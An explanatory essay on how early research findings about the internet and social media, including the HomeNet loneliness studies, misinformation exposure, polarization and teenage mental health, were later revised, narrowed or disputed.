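# How early findings about a technology's social effects get overturned: social media and what it teaches about AI

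## What does it mean for an early finding to be overturned?

When a new communication technology spreads, researchers try to measure how it affects its users, for example whether they see less of their friends, feel lonelier or change their political views. The first studies often reach newspapers and lawmakers before anyone has repeated them. Since 1998, later studies of the internet and social media have repeatedly revised early findings, both of harm and of no harm. Researchers are now producing first estimates of the same kind for AI chatbots, and the older record gives some guidance on how far to trust them. But people use the word "overturned" for several quite different events, and a study of Pittsburgh families in the 1990s helps to distinguish them.

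### The HomeNet study

In 1995 and 1996 researchers on Carnegie Mellon University's HomeNet project gave 93 Pittsburgh families a computer and free internet access. They recruited the families through four high-school journalism programmes and four community organisations. Software recorded how long each person spent online. Participants completed questionnaires before the start and in May 1997 about their loneliness, depressive symptoms, stress, time spent talking with family and the size of their social circle.

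The best-known paper from the project, *Internet paradox* (1998), by Robert Kraut, Michael Patterson and colleagues, covers 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. Heavier users talked less with their families, lost more of their social circle, and became lonelier and more depressed. The paradox was that they used the internet mainly to communicate, which is normally good for people.

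The effects were small. *Researchers Find Sad, Lonely World in Cyberspace* (Harmon, 1998), the New York Times story that first reported the findings, said that each weekly hour online was associated with a rise of 0.03 points on a depression scale from 0 to 3, a rise in loneliness of less than half a percent, and the loss of 2.7 people from a social circle that averaged 66.

Points on a depression scale mean little to people who don't use it, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how much people vary on a scale. Where scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. Suppose the SD of the depression scores was half a point. Then 0.03 points is 0.06 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. That is the effect of one hour online a week, and some participants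 spent an hour a day online. But the per-hour figures can't be extrapolated far, because they would have someone who spent ten hours a week online losing 27 of those 66 acquaintances, which is hard to believe.

In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that researchers want a study to measure. A newspaper reader in 1998 would have assumed that HomeNet's estimand was the difference between having the internet at home and not having it. HomeNet could not measure that, because every family in the analysis had the internet. Kraut told the New York Times columnist Caruso (1998), in *Critics Pick Apart Study on Internet and Depression*, that the team had started with a control group in 1995 but could not keep it because they had little to offer people for filling in questionnaires. The study could therefore only compare heavy users with light users. At best, it estimated the effect of an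 extra hour online each week on people in their first year or two of having the internet at home, when few of their friends were online.

Even that estimate faces two standard threats. The first is confounding, in which a third factor influences both use of a technology and the outcome, so that the two move together without one causing the other. The Stanford researcher Norman Nie pointed out in Science News' *The Social Net* that internet users around 2000 were better educated, wealthier and younger than non-users, and therefore more sociable to begin with. A survey that compared the two groups would make the internet look good for social life. In HomeNet, confounding could have made the internet look harmful instead. Kraut mentioned in a Q&A published by the Markle Foundation, one of the project's funders, that some of the teenagers finished high school during the study and set up email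 lists to keep in touch after they left for college. Leaving for college could make teenagers email more and talk less with their parents, even if the emailing didn't reduce those conversations. Nobody has shown that this produced the HomeNet result, though it can't be ruled out.

The other threat is reverse causation, in which the supposed outcome causes the supposed cause. Lonely people may go online because they are lonely. Kraut's team tried to deal with this by measuring everyone before they had internet access. In simplified form, their model was:

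loneliness at the end = a + b × hours online + c × loneliness at the start + other measured traits + error

Here b is the difference in final loneliness between two people who began equally lonely but differed by one hour of use. The team also found that people who were lonelier or more depressed at the outset did not later use the internet more. Kraut concluded that the design ruled out reverse causation. The design makes reverse causation less likely, but someone who became lonely in the fourth month and then started spending evenings online would have an ordinary loneliness score at the start, high use, and a high score at the end. That person would raise the estimate of b even though internet use had not caused the loneliness.

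A randomised experiment deals with both threats by assigning people to conditions by chance, so that the groups differ on average only in the treatment. Donna Hoffman, a Vanderbilt professor who edited the journal *Marketing Science*, told Caruso that she would have rejected the HomeNet paper because it lacked a control group and a random selection of subjects. Random selection from a population helps establish how widely a result applies, while random assignment to use or non-use helps establish whether the technology caused it. HomeNet used neither. Kraut replied that the team had wanted groups of people who already knew one another, and that the changes were too big to be chance. He may well be right about chance, but confounding can also produce changes that large.

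Little of this reached the headlines. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sad, Lonely World of Internet Users* collected some of them, including "Net Growth Fuels Depression" from ABCNews.com. The university's own press release suggested that parents move computers out of teenagers' bedrooms. Harmon warned, but only well down the story, that the participants were not a random sample and that some unmeasured factor might have caused both the internet use and the social decline. The researchers were more cautious in the Markle Foundation interview, where Kraut said they doubted that the results would be the same in other eras, with more isolated people or with different services.

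### The follow-up

The doubt was justified. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), by Kraut, Sara Kiesler and colleagues, reports that the negative effects had dissipated among 208 of the original participants. A chapter version by Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001), in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, gives the details. The team had surveyed the families a third time in February 1998, when half of the participants had been online for nearly three years and the other half for about two. The sample was larger than 169 because the new analysis included everyone who had completed two of the three surveys. Over the whole period, internet use no longer predicted smaller social circles or less family conversation. Depressive symptoms rose with use in the first 12 to 18 months and fell with use afterwards. Loneliness also rose with use at first but had no association with it later. Only stress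 rose with use throughout.

The same paper reports on a new sample of 406 people in the Pittsburgh area who had recently bought a computer or a television. The team followed them from February 1998 to February 1999. In this sample, more internet use was associated with larger social circles, more face-to-face time with friends and family, more trust in people and better mood. It was also associated with more stress, slightly less knowledge of local affairs and less desire to stay in Pittsburgh.

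These averages combined two opposite patterns. Heavier use went with falling loneliness and rising self-esteem among extraverts, and with the reverse among introverts. The researchers had set out two rival predictions, and the results favoured "rich get richer", which was that people with good social lives would use the internet to improve them further. The other, "social compensation", was that shy or poorly supported people would gain most, because the internet would give them company they lacked.

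This time the researchers had also planned an experiment. They offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and gave the other half, the control group, $225 instead. Within six months 84% of the control households had bought internet access for themselves, against 94% of those in the treatment group. Because the groups now differed so little, the researchers merged them and went back to comparing heavier with lighter users. The positive finding of 2002 therefore rests on the same kind of evidence as the negative finding of 1998. Its measure of internet use was weaker, because it relied on people's own reports rather than the automatic records used in the first study. Where both measures existed, they correlated only 0.42 to 0.55.

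### Why the result changed

Kraut preferred the explanation that the internet had improved. He said in Carnegie Mellon News' *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001) that it was "a better place to be and live" than in 1995. The number of Americans with home access had more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, so participants could reach more of their friends and relatives online, and instant messaging had become available. The team also considered that the participants might have matured as users, or that the 1998 buyers might have been different kinds of people, since the original sample had more teenagers, minority households and computer novices.

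Kiesler and colleagues could test little of this with their data. They acknowledged that following the same people for three years could not separate the effects of growing experience from those of changes in the internet, because both happened over the same period. They argued that something about the later period was the more likely explanation, because a new sample of different people showed similar results at that time. That is reasonable, but the new sample also contained fewer beginners, so experience remains a possible explanation. The researchers could check whether particular uses, such as emailing family or visiting chat rooms, accounted for the effects, but adding those measures to the models made no significant difference. To test directly whether the internet improved because friends had joined it, they would have needed to include in their models how many of each person's friends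 were online, which they did not.

The ideal comparison would be a group of complete beginners who started later. A project called HomeNetToo came close. It gave computers and internet service to 117 low-income adults in a Midwestern city, none of whom had used the internet at home before, and recorded their use for 16 months. *The Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide* reports no effect on depression, number of friends or any other social measure. This is some evidence that being a beginner was not enough to cause the harm, but it isn't strong, since these beginners differed from the HomeNet families in income, age and what they did online.

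It is also possible that the 1998 association never reflected an effect of the internet. A confounder that mattered in the families' first year may have stopped mattering by their third, and neither study can settle whether that happened.

### Five kinds of overturning

Later work can undo an early finding in at least five ways:

1. Reversal. The sign changes: what looked harmful turns out to help, or the other way round.
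2. Shrinkage. The effect keeps its sign, but better or larger studies find much less of it.
3. Flawed design. The original study could not support its conclusion, whatever the truth may be.
4. Expiry. The finding was true when researchers made it, and then the technology, its users or their surroundings changed.
5. Narrowing. The finding stands, but it answers a more limited question than readers thought.

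These call for different responses. After a reversal one should change one's mind about the technology. After the discovery of a flawed design one should go back to whatever one believed before the study, which might have been that the technology is harmful. Expiry leaves the old finding usable for cases that resemble the old conditions, for instance a new product that few of a user's friends have joined. (Researchers call the extent to which a finding still holds at a later time its temporal validity.)

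Expiry fits the HomeNet record better than reversal, the popular account in which scientists said the internet was depressing and then said it wasn't. The follow-up still showed depression and loneliness rising with use during the first period, for which it used largely the same data as the early result. It therefore limited the early result to that period rather than withdrawing it. Within the original families, only the association with depressive symptoms later changed sign, while those with loneliness and social circles faded and the one with stress remained. The broadly positive results came from other people, with a different measure of use. The headline claim that the internet makes people depressed also underwent a narrowing, which required no follow-up because the limits were already visible in the 1998 design. Expiry here applies only to an association. Hoffman questioned whether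 that association was ever an effect, and the failed experiment of 1998 left the question open.

### Findings of no effect

Reassuring results deserve the same suspicion, because an average effect of zero can hide opposite effects in different groups. If extraverts gain about as much from the internet as introverts lose, a study that does not separate them will wrongly suggest that the internet has no effect.

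Design flaws can produce a false null result as easily as a false finding of harm. If Kraut's team had continued their experiment and compared the two groups as assigned, access would have differed by only ten percentage points. The difference in outcomes would then have been about a tenth of the true effect of access, and detecting an effect a tenth of the size takes roughly a hundred times as many people. They would almost certainly have found "no significant effect", and even though the experiment was randomised, that result would have been almost no evidence that access had no effect. Random error in measuring use causes a similar problem, because it tends to pull the estimated association towards zero.

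A study that finds a benefit can have the same flaws as the earlier studies it contradicts. Shaw and Gant's *In Defense of the Internet* (2002) reported that loneliness and depression fell and self-esteem rose among 40 students who each held five online chats with an anonymous partner over four to eight weeks. But every participant chatted online, so the study could not show whether the students would have changed just as much with the passing of the term, or after five friendly conversations in person.

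HomeNetToo shows that a null result can be both imprecise and narrow. By the usual calculation for a simple correlation, a sample of 117 has an 80% chance of detecting an association only if it is about 0.26 or larger. Most of the associations in the 2002 follow-up were under 0.15, so HomeNetToo could easily have missed effects of that size. Its participants mainly looked things up online. They sent about three emails a week and hardly used chat rooms, probably because few of their friends and relatives had internet access, so the result has little bearing on people who used the internet to talk to one another. *The Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide* nonetheless concludes that concerns about a negative social impact are unwarranted, though it adds that the question may need another look once low-income families start using the internet to communicate.

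## How did scholars' view of social media and politics change?

Scholars' opinion on social media and politics swung more widely than their opinion on the internet and loneliness. Until about 2015, most asked whether social media helped citizens take part in politics, and they mostly found that it did. After the 2016 US presidential election, they turned to false news and hatred between parties. From 2017 onwards, researchers concluded in a run of studies that much of the alarm about these problems was exaggerated. These studies tended to measure something different from the earlier ones, and few contradicted them.

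### Hope

*The Benefits of Facebook "Friends"* (Ellison, Steinfield and Lampe, 2007) surveyed 286 students at Michigan State University and found that heavier Facebook users reported more social capital, meaning connections they could draw on for help or information. Shelley Boulianne pooled 36 studies in 2015, and more than 80% of the estimated relationships between social media use and civic or political participation were also positive, as *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* recounts. Social media use may not have caused the participation, because people who care about politics both vote more and follow politics online. Boulianne noted that studies following the same people over time were less likely than one-off surveys to find a significant positive relationship.

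When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, journalists wrote of "Facebook revolutions". Tufekci and Wilson (2012), in *Social Media and the Decision to Participate in Political Protest*, surveyed about a thousand people who had protested in Cairo's Tahrir Square and found that social media users were more likely to have come on the first day. But everyone in the sample had protested, so the survey could not show how many would have stayed at home without social media. Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, searched the literature up to September 2021 and found no study of causal effects on participation in the authoritarian states of Africa or the Middle East. The best-known example from the hopeful period therefore never had strong evidence behind it, but nobody has refuted it either.

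The period's strongest study was a randomised experiment on Facebook. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, assigned every adult American who opened the site on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections, to one of three groups:

- About 60 million people saw a notice with a reminder to vote, a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked the button.
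- About 611,000 saw the same notice without the pictures.
- About 613,000 saw no notice.

The team then matched 6.3 million users to public records of who had voted. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' pictures than in the control group. The notice without pictures made no difference. The standard error for the main effect was 0.17 points, so the plausible range is about 0.06 to 0.72 points. That is wide for an experiment on 61 million people because only 1% of users were in the control group and the researchers could match only about a tenth of them, which left about 63,000 people for comparison.

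The experiment also measured spillover, the effect of showing one person the notice on whether their friends voted. The researchers ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on the site and counted the top fifth as close, which gave the average user about ten close friends. Facebook had assigned the notices at random, so the researchers could compare close friends of people who saw the notice with those of people who did not. A person's chance of voting rose by 0.224 percentage points for each close friend who saw the notice. Other Facebook friends had no detectable influence on voting. Bond and colleagues estimated that the notice produced 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through close friends, together equal to 0.14% of the voting-age population.

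Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Turnout was 74.08% with the messages and 73.91% without them, a gap that could be due to chance. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010 made the comparison more precise and gave an estimate of 0.24 percentage points, with a range of 0.03 to 0.44. The team estimated that the messages produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through close friends. These results supported the original finding, though the direct effect was only just distinguishable from zero. The headline on National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* credited "ads" as well as friends, but the notice in that experiment was a neutral reminder that had no measurable effect unless it showed people their friends.

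Bond and colleagues argued that small effects could matter, since 537 votes had decided Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain drew a darker conclusion from their finding in 2014, warning that a company able to add several hundred thousand votes could choose to show its reminder only to supporters of one party.

### Alarm

People worried about online politics before 2016. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser argued that personalised software would show people only what they already agreed with. One of his main examples was two friends who searched Google for "BP" during the company's oil spill and got different results. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who worked at Facebook, tested the idea properly on 10.1 million American users who had stated their political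 leaning. It compared the news their friends shared with what the ranking software displayed and what they clicked on. Ranking reduced the share of news from the other side by about 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals, and users' own clicks reduced it by a further 17% and 6%. These reductions were too small to create the bubble Pariser described. The paper's summary stresses that choice mattered more than ranking, but this was true only of conservatives.

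The idea spread anyway after Donald Trump's victory. President Obama said that the spread of misinformation and conspiracy theories was polarizing the electorate much more sharply, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt called social media "one of our biggest problems". Reporters had found that in the campaign's last three months, the most popular false stories drew more shares, reactions and comments on Facebook than the most popular real ones.

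The first academic estimates were less dramatic. The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow counted about 30 million Facebook shares of false stories favouring Trump and 8 million of stories favouring Hillary Clinton. But they also estimated that the average adult had seen and remembered roughly one such story, and calculated that a single false article would have needed to be as persuasive as 36 television adverts to change the election result. The share counts were repeated much more widely than this calculation, in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* and many other papers.

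In March 2018 the Observer and the New York Times reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that had worked for Trump's campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. The firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, had boasted in 2016 of a model that predicted the personality of every American adult, which would let a campaign tailor its adverts to each voter's personality. The firm did misuse the data, but its claim about persuasion was a sales pitch, and nobody has published a test of whether its adverts changed any votes.

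Some academic work seemed to support the pitch. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) showed adverts to more than three million Facebook users and found that those matched to a person's extraversion or openness drew up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases. The adverts were for cosmetics and phone games, which people have less reason to resist than appeals to change their vote. After a long investigation, the UK Information Commissioner's Office told Parliament in 2020 that the firm had relied largely on widely available methods and that some of its own staff had doubted its public claims.

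None of this overturned the hopeful studies. Jones and colleagues published their confirmation of the voting experiment in 2017, when the alarm was near its height. An election had led researchers to shift from asking whether social media brings people into politics to asking how it affects their beliefs and loyalties once they are involved. The new data were mostly counts of shares and comments, which outsiders could collect easily but are a poor measure of what an ordinary user sees.

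### Deflation

Better data on exposure arrived within a few years. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched the Twitter accounts of 16,442 people to voter registration records. They reconstructed each person's feed from a sample of posts by the accounts that person followed, and counted political links to about 300 unreliable sites. These sites supplied 5.0% of all political links in the feeds, but 1% of the people received 80% of the links to them. For the average person among the other 99%, the unreliable sites' share was 1.18%. If people see one post in twenty, that comes to about ten links to these sites in the last month of the campaign. Sharing was even more concentrated, with 0.1% of the panel responsible for almost 80% of it. This explains how false stories could top the engagement rankings while most people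 rarely saw them.

Web-browsing records gave a similar picture, though how reassuring it looks depends on the measure. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler found that 44.3% of Americans visited at least one of 490 untrustworthy sites around the 2016 election, but those visits made up only about 6% of all visits to news sites. An earlier version of their analysis, with a shorter list of sites, had put the share of Americans at 27%. The University of Exeter's press release, *Facebook "prominent gateway" to untrustworthy websites during 2016 US presidential election*, opened with Facebook's role in sending people to the sites and only then mentioned that the sites' reach had been overstated.

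By 2020 the figure had fallen. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election* (Moore, Dahlke and Hancock, 2023) found that 26.2% of Americans visited an untrustworthy site, even though the study used a list of such sites more than three times as long and included phones. Facebook's share of referrals to these sites fell from 15.1% to 5.6%. The share of people visiting them fell mainly among those who read liberal news. In the tenth of the public with the most conservative news diet, 85% had visited one in 2016, and the fall by 2020 was too small to distinguish from chance.

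All these studies classify whole websites, so they miss false claims in pictures, in posts without links and in politicians' speeches. They also count true articles on unreliable sites as exposure to false news. Measuring exposure also doesn't show how false news affects the people who see it. Guess, Lockett and colleagues (2020) studied those effects with observational and experimental data in *"Fake news" may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims*. They tentatively concluded that false news makes people more likely to believe false claims but may otherwise have little effect.

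*Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) combined nine existing measures of polarization into an index, using data already collected by the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. One of the measures was affective polarization, dislike of people who support the opposing political party. Between 1996 and 2012 the index rose by 0.38 points among people aged 75 and over and by 0.05 among those under 40. In 2012 fewer than 20% of the older group used social media, compared with 80% of the younger. If social media were the main cause, one would expect polarization to have risen more among the younger group. The final version extended the data to 2016, and according to Brown University's *Web use does not account for the rapid growth in political polarization* (2017), affective polarization grew three times as fast among over-65s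 as among people aged 18 to 39.

The age comparison is good evidence against the simplest story, but it has two weak points. First, a cause that grows over time should have its largest effect where it grows most, and internet access grew by similar amounts among old and young until 2008, then faster among the old. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about internet access in general, but stronger evidence about social media, which no age group used at first. Second, the internet could polarize old people indirectly, if young people polarized online influence their grandparents or change which politicians succeed and what television covers. Boxell and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and Shapiro said that they did not rule out some role for the internet, though the university's headline was less cautious.

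Later research undermined claims about mass persuasion the most. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 49 randomised experiments run in real campaigns. Its best estimate of the effect of letters, phone calls and doorstep visits on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero. Few of the experiments tested online adverts and none tested personality targeting, so the result makes Cambridge Analytica's claims implausible but does not test them directly. On Russian interference, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023) linked repeated surveys of Americans to their Twitter feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts, and exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. The study was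 not randomised, and it would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Bond and colleagues found, which was a fraction of a percentage point.

### Two reviews

The fullest statement of the view that social media does less harm than commonly believed is a review in Nature, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) dispute three common beliefs: that the average person sees a great deal of false and extreme content, that algorithms are the main reason people see it, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarization.

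Budak and colleagues argue in large part that counts of exposure to harmful content were reported without the totals needed to interpret them. Facebook estimated that posts by Russian trolls reached up to 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, a number that newspapers and politicians repeated for years. Those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. On YouTube, 6.3% of users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020, and only 0.4% of algorithmic recommendations led to such channels. Many viewers already subscribed to the channels or followed links from elsewhere. Budak and colleagues also cite experiments that changed people's feeds or paid them to leave Facebook, most of which had little or no measurable effect on affective polarization.

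However, content that makes up a small share of what people see does not necessarily have a small effect. Its harm depends on how many people see it and what it does to each of them. Most of a feed is family news and entertainment, so any political content looks negligible by comparison. In their review, Budak and colleagues make a stronger case about exposure than about effects. They argue mainly that nobody has shown large harms, which is different from showing that harms are small, and they write that the question of social media's overall effect on society is probably unanswerable. They think platforms almost certainly cause some problems and that harm is most likely among the small groups who see most of the extreme content. They also think harm may be worse outside the USA and Western Europe, where there is little research.

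Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed a wider literature and reached a gloomier conclusion. They collected 496 articles on digital media and politics and classified the 354 associations reported for the ten most-studied outcomes as good or bad for democracy. More digital media use was associated with more political participation and, less consistently, more political knowledge, but also with lower trust in institutions and more polarization, populism and hate. The 24 articles that used causal methods showed broadly the same pattern.

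The method counts the direction of each effect and ignores its size, so a trivial effect weighs as much as a large one. It also depends on what researchers choose to publish. Among studies that did not share their data, 103 associations were beneficial and 33 detrimental; among those that did, the figures were 19 and 14. Selective reporting may therefore explain some of the beneficial findings. *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"* (Xia, Ye and Debnath, 2025) reproduced the main results and added 110 newer papers. This replication checks the review's sorting and counting, but it does not remove any confounding in the original studies. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *The evidence is piling up*, announced that digital media "threatens democracy". In the same release, Lisa Oswald, who co-wrote the review, described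 the accumulating evidence as correlational and said that researchers most needed to find out "What causes what?"

The two reviews disagree less than their titles suggest, because they cover different questions. Budak and colleagues examine false and inflammatory posts, and explicitly exclude trust and mental health. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues examine any use of digital media, including just having internet access. The reviews also draw on different results from the same experiment. When economists paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, the participants' views on policy became less polarized, but their dislike of the other party did not measurably change. The first result is treated as evidence of polarization in one review, and the second as evidence against it in the other.

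The debate on echo chambers has the same ambiguity. Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* (2022) finds no support for the filter-bubble hypothesis. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues report that social media and search engines tend to broaden the range of news people see, while studies of who follows or talks to whom keep finding like-minded clusters, and both results can be true.

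### Hate crime, trust and populist voting

Some of the strongest evidence of harm comes from quasi-experiments, in which researchers compare places that got more or less of a technology by historical accident. For example, the founder of VK, Russia's main social network, was a student in St Petersburg, and his fellow students were its first users. Their home cities adopted VK earlier than similar cities whose students had attended the same university a few years before or after. If these cities did not differ in other relevant ways, later differences between them can be attributed to VK.

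*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) used this accident to study the 2011 demonstrations against electoral fraud. A 10% increase in VK users raised the number of protesters by about 19%. The claims about Egypt had lacked this kind of evidence. *Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) applied the same method to ethnic hate crime. VK increased such crime only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong, and the effect was greatest for attacks by several people. The network seems to have helped like-minded people find one another and act, whether to demand fair elections or to attack minorities.

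*From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2023) compared US counties that took up Twitter early because it was promoted at a Texas festival in 2007 with otherwise similar counties. Anti-Muslim hate crimes rose more in the early-adopting counties after Trump began his campaign. *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* (Akhtar, Hoang-Le and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect was stronger in cities and weaker where people were better educated.

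These results are compatible with the low averages in the exposure studies. Very few people commit hate crimes, so a platform could increase such crimes substantially without changing its users' average opinion. A survey of a few thousand people would include hardly any perpetrators.

The arrival of mobile internet allowed a similar comparison for trust and voting. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) combined data on the spread of 3G networks with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries. Approval of governments fell as coverage grew, though only where the internet was uncensored, and in Europe populist parties gained votes at the expense of governing ones. They also found that mobile internet helped expose real corruption, so part of the loss of trust may have been justified. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues had the same difficulty judging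 falling trust in authoritarian governments, and declined to classify it as good or bad. Because 3G gave people access to the whole internet at once, the study can't separate the effects of social media from those of online news, or the effects of false stories from those of accurate ones.

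## Why do studies of social media and teenagers' mental health disagree?

Researchers on social media and politics often disagree because they measure different things. That explains less of the disagreement about teenagers' mental health, since many researchers in that field analyse the same few surveys and pool the same experiments. They still disagree about whether social media contributed to the rise in depression among teenagers after 2010, and some disagree about whether the same number is alarming or trivial.

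### The rise after 2010

Twenge, Joiner and colleagues (2018), in *Increases in Depressive Symptoms, Suicide-Related Outcomes, and Suicide Rates Among U.S. Adolescents*, combined two long-running surveys of American schoolchildren, totaling 506,820 participants, with official records of suicides. Between 2010 and 2015, the share of teenagers with many depressive symptoms rose from 16.1% to 21.5%. Most of the increase was among girls, for whom the share rose from 16.7% to 26.4%. The suicide rate rose by 31% among 13- to 18-year-olds overall and by 65% among girls, though the girls' rate remained much lower than the boys'.

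Twenge and colleagues then looked for activities that could explain the rise in depression. Teenagers who did more of the activity had to be in worse mental health, and the activity had to have become more common as depression rose. Using social media and electronic devices met both conditions. Homework didn't, because teenagers who did more of it were less depressed, and television didn't, because teenagers were watching less of it. The researchers concluded that screen time and depression had probably not risen together by coincidence, but acknowledged that they couldn't be certain without experiments.

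The first condition is easy to meet in such large surveys, where even very weak correlations pass statistical tests. Among girls, the correlation between social media use and depressive symptoms was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among boys it was 0.01, which could have been chance. The figures for electronic devices, a category that included computer games, were more striking. Of the teenagers who used devices for five or more hours a day, 48% reported at least one of four warning signs, which ranged from two weeks of sadness to a suicide attempt, compared with 29% of those who used them for one hour.

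Neither figure shows what caused what. Twenge and colleagues recognised that unhappy teenagers may withdraw to their bedrooms and phones. In response, they cited three studies in which Facebook use seemed to lower mood, but the participants were adults. Trouble at home or at school could also make a teenager both more depressed and more likely to be online. Other factors can also hide harm. Teenagers who saw their friends more in person used social media more and tended to be less depressed. When the researchers adjusted for in-person time with friends, the correlation among girls rose from 0.06 to 0.08.

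The second condition is weaker still, because anything that grew steadily after 2010 will appear to track depression. The yearly suicide rate had a correlation of 0.97 with smartphone ownership, but this rests on nine yearly figures, and the researchers had no smartphone data before 2011 and assumed steady growth up to then. Suicide also correlated with income inequality. The survey question on electronic devices gave game consoles and the internet as examples in 2009, but by 2013 it also listed smartphones, YouTube and Facebook, so some of the recorded growth in use may come from the longer list. Romer (2019), in *Screen Use and Suicide in US Youth*, pointed out that homicide among young people had risen along with suicide while most other signs of ill health improved, a combination that social media does not obviously explain.

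### Thousands of analyses of the same surveys

In January 2019, the Oxford psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published a study of how much such findings depend on the analyst's choices. Orben describes it in detail in *Improving Transparency*, a thesis chapter. To study whether technology makes teenagers unhappy, researchers must decide which survey questions measure unhappiness, which measure technology use, and which other differences between teenagers to adjust for. One of the American surveys has 13 usable questions on well-being, and averaging different subsets of them gives 8,191 possible measures. Published papers had used many of these, often without explaining why.

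Orben and Przybylski used specification curve analysis, which involves running all the defensible combinations of analytical choices and ordering the results from most negative to most positive. They applied it to the two American surveys that Twenge had used and to a British survey of children born around 2000. The American surveys allowed 372 and 40,966 combinations. The British one allowed about 604 million, of which they ran 20,004.

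The median results were all slightly negative. Teenagers whose technology use was one standard deviation above average had well-being 0.035, 0.005 or 0.032 standard deviations below average, depending on the survey. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, so knowing a teenager's screen time hardly helps to predict how happy they are. In the British data, wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with well-being than technology use did. In one American survey, the negative association for eating potatoes was almost as strong as the one for technology use. Orben judged that the effects were probably too small to justify changing policy.

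The analysis also showed that the way Twenge's team combined questions gave a more negative association with social media than about 88% of the alternatives. That doesn't mean the team chose it for that reason, but readers of the original paper couldn't have known that most other choices would have given a less negative one.

One of the choices that mattered most in the British data was who rated the teenagers' well-being. When teenagers rated their own, the median association was −0.046, but when their parents rated it, the association disappeared. Perhaps teenagers in a gloomy mood report both more problems and more screen time, which would create a spurious correlation. Or perhaps parents don't notice when their children are depressed.

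The other choice was whether to adjust for family and personal circumstances, such as the mother's mental health, the child's closeness to the parents and the child's attitude to school. Adjusting for these reduced the association from −0.068 to −0.005. It also removed about 40% of the sample, because many families had not answered all the questions. Whether the adjustment was right depends on what came first. If a boy hates school and goes online to escape it, his dislike of school is a confounder, and failing to adjust for it exaggerates the harm. If he comes to hate school because he stays up all night on his phone and falls behind, his dislike is part of the harm, and adjusting for it hides the effect. Researchers can't tell which happened from data collected at a single point in time.

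*Underestimating digital media harm* (Twenge, Haidt and colleagues, 2020), published in the same journal, objected to the conclusion. In 2022, Twenge and Haidt re-ran the analysis with two other researchers and got the same results when they used Orben and Przybylski's settings. They then examined social media separately from television and other screens, and girls separately from boys. They also stopped adjusting for anything that social media might itself affect, and kept one long questionnaire from dominating the British results. With these changes, the median associations between social media and mental health among girls ranged from −0.11 to −0.24, which would explain roughly 1% to 6% of the variation.

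Researchers agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which question to ask. Someone worried about Instagram and 13-year-old girls learns little from an average that includes boys watching television. Twenge had reported a difference between girls and boys before the 2019 study, so the narrower focus was not simply a search for the most alarming result. Dropping the adjustments is harder to defend, because some of the circumstances they account for are probably confounders. The headline of the University of Oxford's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds* (2019) also overstated how widely its figure applied. The 0.4% was the highest of three medians, not an upper limit, and the median for hours of social media use alone in the British survey was 0.9%.

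Both sides also relied on misleading comparisons. Twenge and Haidt's team answered the comparison with eating potatoes by pointing out that social media had a stronger association with girls' mental health than sexual assault did. But how much variation something explains depends on how common it is as well as how much harm it does. Sexual assault can devastate its victims and still explain little of the variation in mental health among all girls, most of whom have not experienced it.

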